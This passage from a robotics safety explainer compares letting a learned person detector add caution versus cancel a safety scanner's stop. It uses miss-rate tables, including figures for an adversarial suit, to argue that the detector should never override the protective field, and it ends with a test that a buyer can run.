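A builder can connect a learned person detector to a protective field in two ways. The first lets the detector only add caution, so the robot also slows or stops when the detector reports a person whom the field has not caught. The second lets the detector cancel a stop, so the robot ignores an object in the field unless the detector reports a person there. As stopping rules, they are the OR rule and the AND rule again:

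adds caution: stop if the field is occupied OR the detector reports a person

cancels a stop: stop if the field is occupied AND the detector reports a person

The limits derived earlier imply that the first rule misses no more people than the field alone would, and the second misses at least as many as the detector alone would.

The table uses two invented figures, a miss rate of 1 person in 100,000 for the field and 1% for the detector when people wear ordinary clothes. The last column uses the 76.5% miss rate that Zhu and colleagues measured for a mid-fusion detector on footage of their suit, and assumes that the suit doesn't affect the scanner.

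| Arrangement | People missed in ordinary clothes | People missed in the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Protective field alone | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Detector may add caution | 0.001% at most | 0.001% at most |
| Detector may cancel a stop | 1% at least | 76.5% at least |

The 76.5% applies to single images. If the detector finds the person in a later image, the robot will still stop, but it will have less room to do so. There seems to be no published trial of a learned detector cancelling a safety scanner's stop. However, the order of the rows follows from the rules, so better measurements would change only the size of the gap.

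A more careful builder could let the detector cancel a stop only when it identifies a pallet, instead of whenever it fails to find a person. This helps because an attacker would have to make a person look like a pallet, not just lower the detector's score for a person. But the detector could still correctly identify a pallet or a loaded trolley and cancel the stop while a worker is standing beside it or pushing it. To prevent this, the software could ignore only the laser points inside the box the network draws around the load, and stop for any others in the field. The worker's safety would then depend on a trained network drawing that box tightly, and many of the detectors described earlier drew loose ones.

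Makers of safety sensors already treat cancellation as a risk. Leuze's radar has a muting function that switches off detection by one or more sensors, and Leuze classes this function as safety-related. The muting request arrives on two separate channels, and the controller treats a disagreement between them as an error. SICK says that signals for switching between fields on its own devices generally need at least two channels.

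Two channels protect against a broken wire or a failed contact. If one network misses a person and sends that result down both channels, they agree and the check passes. A builder could connect a separate detector to each channel, so that both detectors must be wrong to cancel a stop. With the colour and thermal detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested, between 25.6% and 61.2% of people in the suit would still have been missed by both detectors, which is far worse than leaving the field unchanged.

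Letting a detector restart a stopped robot is a less obvious way of letting it cancel the stop. If the robot is released because the detector detects only a pallet, a person it missed is as exposed as if it had prevented the stop. SICK allows an automatic reset only in special cases, such as where nobody can be in the danger area without triggering the protective device.

Safety can also come to depend on a detector that was meant only to add caution. Suppose a builder raises the robot's speed to 2 m/s but keeps the 93.5 cm field, reasoning that the detector will slow the robot to 1 m/s whenever a person is ahead. If the detector misses someone, the robot is still moving at 2 m/s when that person enters the field. It covers 34 cm before the brakes engage and hits the person at about 1.7 m/s. To avoid this, the field has to be sized for the robot's actual speed, whatever the detector reports.

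A buyer can check for both problems by forcing the detector's output to "nobody there" and driving the robot toward a dummy, testing every speed it uses as well as restarts. If the robot still stops in time on every run, the detector only adds caution.
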